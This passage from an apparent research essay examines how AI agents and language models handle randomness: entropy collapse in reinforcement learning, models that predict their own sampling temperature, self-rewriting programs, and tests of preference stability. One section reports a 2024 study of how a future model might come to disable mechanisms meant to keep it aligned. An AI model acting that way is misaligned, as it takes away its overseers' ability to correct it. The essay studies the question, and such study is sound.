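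Entropy targets remain common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as the usual method, and *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) applies one to diffusion policies. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) constrains the entropy of whole trajectories. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026), the target falls on a schedule during training, so the agent becomes less random. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains an underwater robot to follow pipelines, stops the temperature from falling below 0.018. In all these systems, the designers decide how random the agent will be, and the agent adjusts its temperature to fit their choice.

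### Falling entropy in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary and samples the next one from the softmax of those scores. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model must answer with a single token, its choice follows the economists' logit model exactly.

Developers often train these models on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and reward correct solutions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that unless the developers intervene, the model's entropy drops sharply early in training and its performance then levels off. They fitted the relation

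R = −a × exp(H) + b

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants. exp(H) can be read as the effective number of tokens the model is choosing among. It is 1 for a model that is certain, and would be 2.04 for the agent with options A, B and C at T = 1. Performance rises as this number falls, up to a ceiling of b − a when the entropy reaches zero.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports such a decline in a model trained to search for information. The model's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and it stopped exploring. If the fitted relation held for this run, the model had by then used about 65% of the improvement available at the start.

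The cause lies in how training changes the scores. If training adds a small amount d(a) to the score of each token a, the entropy changes by approximately

−Cov(ln p(a), d(a))

where Cov is the covariance under the model's current probabilities. So entropy falls when the tokens that gain the most are those the model already favours. Take the softmax agent at T = 1 again. Raising A's score by 0.1 lowers its entropy by 0.026, while raising C's score by 0.1 increases it by 0.009. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which explains the steady decline.

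Nobody has to lower the sampling temperature for this to happen, because widening the gaps between the scores has the same effect.

Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies, both aimed at the tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes the model for changing their probabilities. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running both methods, reports that after entropy levelled off under ordinary training, KL-Cov kept it more than ten times as high. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.8 to 52.2 for a model with 32 billion parameters, and from 38.6 to 40.6 for one with 7 billion.

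Other papers explore different ways to control entropy. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) sorts updates by whether a token was already likely and whether its probability rose or fell. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) controls entropy through the temperature at which the model samples answers during training. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that too much entropy is also harmful, because noise can then overwhelm the learning signal.

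Later results cast doubt on how general the fitted relation is. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods at two model sizes and found that their final accuracy didn't follow their entropy. One method drove entropy close to zero early on, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 77.2% for the best method. At the same size, Clip-Cov's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as the model's answers hit the length limit and stopped giving a result in the required form.

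The value of randomness also depends on how many attempts the model gets. In the same comparison, the method that was most accurate when the model always chose its most likely token was not the best when the model could sample 64 answers and needed only one to be right. A model at zero temperature gives the same answer all 64 times, so the extra attempts don't help if that answer is wrong.

Training of this kind rewards correct answers and gives no credit for variety, so it treats randomness much as the error account does. But the model may lose a useful hedge. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the more a model's entropy collapsed, the worse its confidence matched its accuracy. Such a model resembles a hedging agent that has stopped doubting its utilities without learning that they were right.

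A rule can also set the sampling temperature based on reward. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) gives a probability to each of several candidate temperatures. After the model has answered a batch of problems, the method calculates how likely each answer would have been at each temperature, then favours the temperatures that make well-rewarded answers more likely. For A, B and C, it would favour the coldest candidate, since A becomes more likely each time the temperature is lowered. On a harder problem, where the model rarely gives the best answer, it could favour a warmer one.

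### Models that predict their own temperature

Developers normally choose a language model's sampling temperature by hand and use it for a whole answer. *The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025) introduces AutoDeco, which lets the model set a new temperature for each token. AutoDeco leaves the language model unchanged and adds two small networks that take its internal state as input. One predicts the temperature, and the other predicts top-p, a cutoff that restricts sampling to the most likely tokens.

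They trained the two networks on solutions that language models had written to mathematics problems, and scored them by how much probability they gave to each token in the solution. It is easiest to see what this teaches the temperature network by leaving out the cutoff. If y is the token in the solution and z(a) is the model's score for token a, the logarithm of y's probability changes with precision at the rate

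z(y) − Σ p(a)z(a)

Training therefore lowers the temperature wherever the solution's token scored above the model's average and raises it wherever that token scored below. Suppose tokens A, B and C score 3, 2 and 0. If the solution always uses A, the best temperature is zero. If similar solutions use A, B and C in the proportions 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, the best temperature is 1.

The temperature therefore reflects how uncertain the next token is, and it should fall when that uncertainty is small, much as a hedging agent's would. But the objective rewards good predictions, which isn't the same as rewarding good choices. With those proportions, a model that always chose A would match the solution 70.5% of the time, compared with 56.6% for one sampling at T = 1.

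Even so, complete cooling did worse in practice. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems, in percent.

| Model | Always the likeliest token | Temperature 1 | AutoDeco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 42.50 | 42.59 | 46.05 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.58 | 34.76 | 37.37 |
| Qwen3-30B | 52.25 | 56.05 | 56.54 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.50 | 56.64 | 58.13 |

This doesn't contradict the proof that cooling helps an agent whose utilities are correct. A token's score measures how likely it is to come next, not how much it helps the model reach the right answer, and a series of likely tokens can still lead to a wrong answer. The best single temperature also varied with the task. For the Llama model, it was 0.8 on one set of mathematics problems and 0.3 on a set of science questions. AutoDeco came within a point of the best fixed settings, which Wang and colleagues had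 found by tuning on the test questions.

AutoDeco's temperatures also reflect its designers' choices. On many tokens the model's first guess was already correct, so the best temperature was close to zero, and the network learned to set temperatures too low. Wang and colleagues therefore ignored a large random share of these tokens during training, 60% for example. They also gave less weight to tokens the model had rated very unlikely, which would otherwise have pushed some temperatures too high.

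The model sometimes changed its temperature when a user asked for more certain or more varied answers, without being trained to. Wang and colleagues then trained it to do this reliably. Its average temperature was 0.72 without a request, 0.61 when the user asked for low diversity and 0.82 for high diversity. A request for no randomness at all lowered the temperature only modestly, whereas an agent that understood the request and had full control of its temperature would have set it to zero.

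### Programs that rewrite their own search

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) studies programs that come closer to fully modifying themselves. Each program has one part that performs tasks and another that rewrites code, including its own. Both parts call a language model that stays fixed. The system keeps an archive of all the programs it has produced. It picks some of them at random as parents, has each parent write a modified version of itself, tests the new versions and adds them to the archive.

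The draw favours parents with high scores and few offspring. A program's weight is

1/(1 + exp(−10(s − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

where s is its score, m is the average of the three best scores so far, and n is the number of working programs it has already produced. For programs well below m, the first factor is close to softmax at a temperature of 0.1. If neither has offspring, a program that scores m is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 0.3 less.

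Zhang and colleagues compared this with a version that had no archive, in which each new program replaced the last. Without the archive, the median test score over five runs fell from 0.710 to 0.0 at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, and from 0.372 to 0.116 at designing rewards for a simulated robot. This version's results varied widely, with confidence intervals reaching 0.560 and 0.348. Some of the gap on the first task came from formatting, since the initial program scored zero because its answers weren't in the required form. Removing the archive also removed the random draw, so the comparison can't show how much the randomness contributed. The archive alone might help by letting the system go back to an earlier program after a bad change.

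In those experiments the programs couldn't alter how the system picked parents. In a further experiment, described in an appendix, the system began by picking parents uniformly at random, as softmax does at an infinite temperature, and the newest program could rewrite the selection rule.

In all five runs, the programs replaced uniform selection within the first few rounds. They wrote versions of upper confidence bound, a standard method that adds a bonus to each candidate's score and shrinks the bonus as the candidate gets more tries. The basic form always picks the candidate with the highest total, so it explores without any random draw. The programs also wrote softmax rules with a temperature, and later made the temperature depend on the size of the archive and on recent progress. In several runs, they added a check for stagnation. One such check increased the weight on exploration by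 40% when the scores had become nearly identical.

The average score over the two tasks was 0.428 with uniform selection throughout, 0.491 when the programs could edit the rule, and 0.532 with the rule Zhang and colleagues wrote by hand. None of these differences was statistically significant.

This is the clearest of these cases of a system reducing its own randomness, and its behavior fits an agent that uses randomness as a tool. The programs moved away from uniform selection, but often kept some randomness and increased exploration when progress stalled. However, uniform selection is already as random as possible, so a change toward less randomness was almost inevitable. The language model's training data also presumably included upper confidence bounds and softmax, so the programs may have been reproducing familiar code. The programs changed only how the system searched for better programs,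 and they could not control the random sampling of the language model that wrote the code.

### Whether models have stable preferences

A language model can have reasons to keep or lower its temperature only if its preferences are fairly stable. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) studied how a future model might come to disable the mechanisms meant to keep it aligned. They named two risk factors, unstable preferences and a tendency to step back from a task and reconsider priorities. Among other tests, they checked whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had preference cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They found that both risk factors increased with scale and capability.

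Preference cycles are a poor measure of instability unless the tester accounts for temperature. A softmax agent with fixed utilities of 3, 2 and 0 that compares each pair once will produce a cycle about 6% of the time at T = 1, 0.4% of the time at T = 0.5, and 25% of the time at a very high temperature. Asking each question repeatedly would distinguish random choice from preferences that are actually cyclic.

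More recent evidence mostly suggests the opposite. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models by making them carry out the tasks they picked, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found highly consistent preferences in five leading models. However, *Incoherent Values?* tests for preference cycles by slightly improving one option, and concludes that models still fall somewhat short of full coherence. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison with the 2024 results, but the earlier trend no longer seems a reliable guide to current models.

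A lower temperature would also make a model's preferences look stronger. None of these studies let a model change its own randomness.

### How to test for a choice

In soft actor-critic and language-model training, an outside process changes the agent's randomness, so neither shows that the agent would have chosen the same change. AutoDeco sets its own temperature, but it follows a prediction rule that others trained into it. Even the self-rewriting programs were following an instruction to modify their code.

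A better experiment would test what an agent does when it can edit its own temperature and isn't trained on the result. A language model could estimate the values of three options, and a short program could choose among them by softmax, using a temperature stored in a file. Before a block of choices, the experimenters would let the model change the temperature.

The model may have read that low temperatures suit mathematics and high ones suit poetry, so the file shouldn't use the word "temperature". In half the trials, a larger number in the file could mean less randomness, and the model would have to work out the effect from a log of past choices. In other trials, the number could have no effect. If the model changed it just as often in those trials, it would be reacting to the chance to change the number rather than to the randomness.

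The offer should also come at different stages, because the answer may itself be random. Suppose the options are worth 3, 2 and 0, and the program that chooses among them also draws the answer to the offer at T = 1. With one choice remaining, an agent that regards its randomness as error agrees to lower its temperature to zero only somewhat more often than one that values variety. Telling them apart with a 5% chance of error either way would take about 85 offers, each to a fresh copy of the agent. With ten choices remaining, a single offer would be enough to tell them apart correctly 97% of the time.

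Starting copies of the agent at different temperatures would distinguish more of the explanations for its randomness. If the randomness is error, copies that start at T = 0.5, 1 and 2 should all cool to zero. If it saves effort, they should converge on a temperature above zero, which should fall when the experimenters reduce the effort thinking takes. If it is a hedge against uncertainty about the options' values, they should cool once the experimenters confirm those values. If the agent values its randomness, each copy should keep its starting temperature.

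An agent that ignored the offer would also keep its starting temperature, so the experimenters should add a reward for lowering it. An indifferent agent should accept a very small reward. An agent at T = 1 that values variety should usually refuse unless the reward exceeds 0.349 per choice, the amount it would lose by becoming a maximizer.
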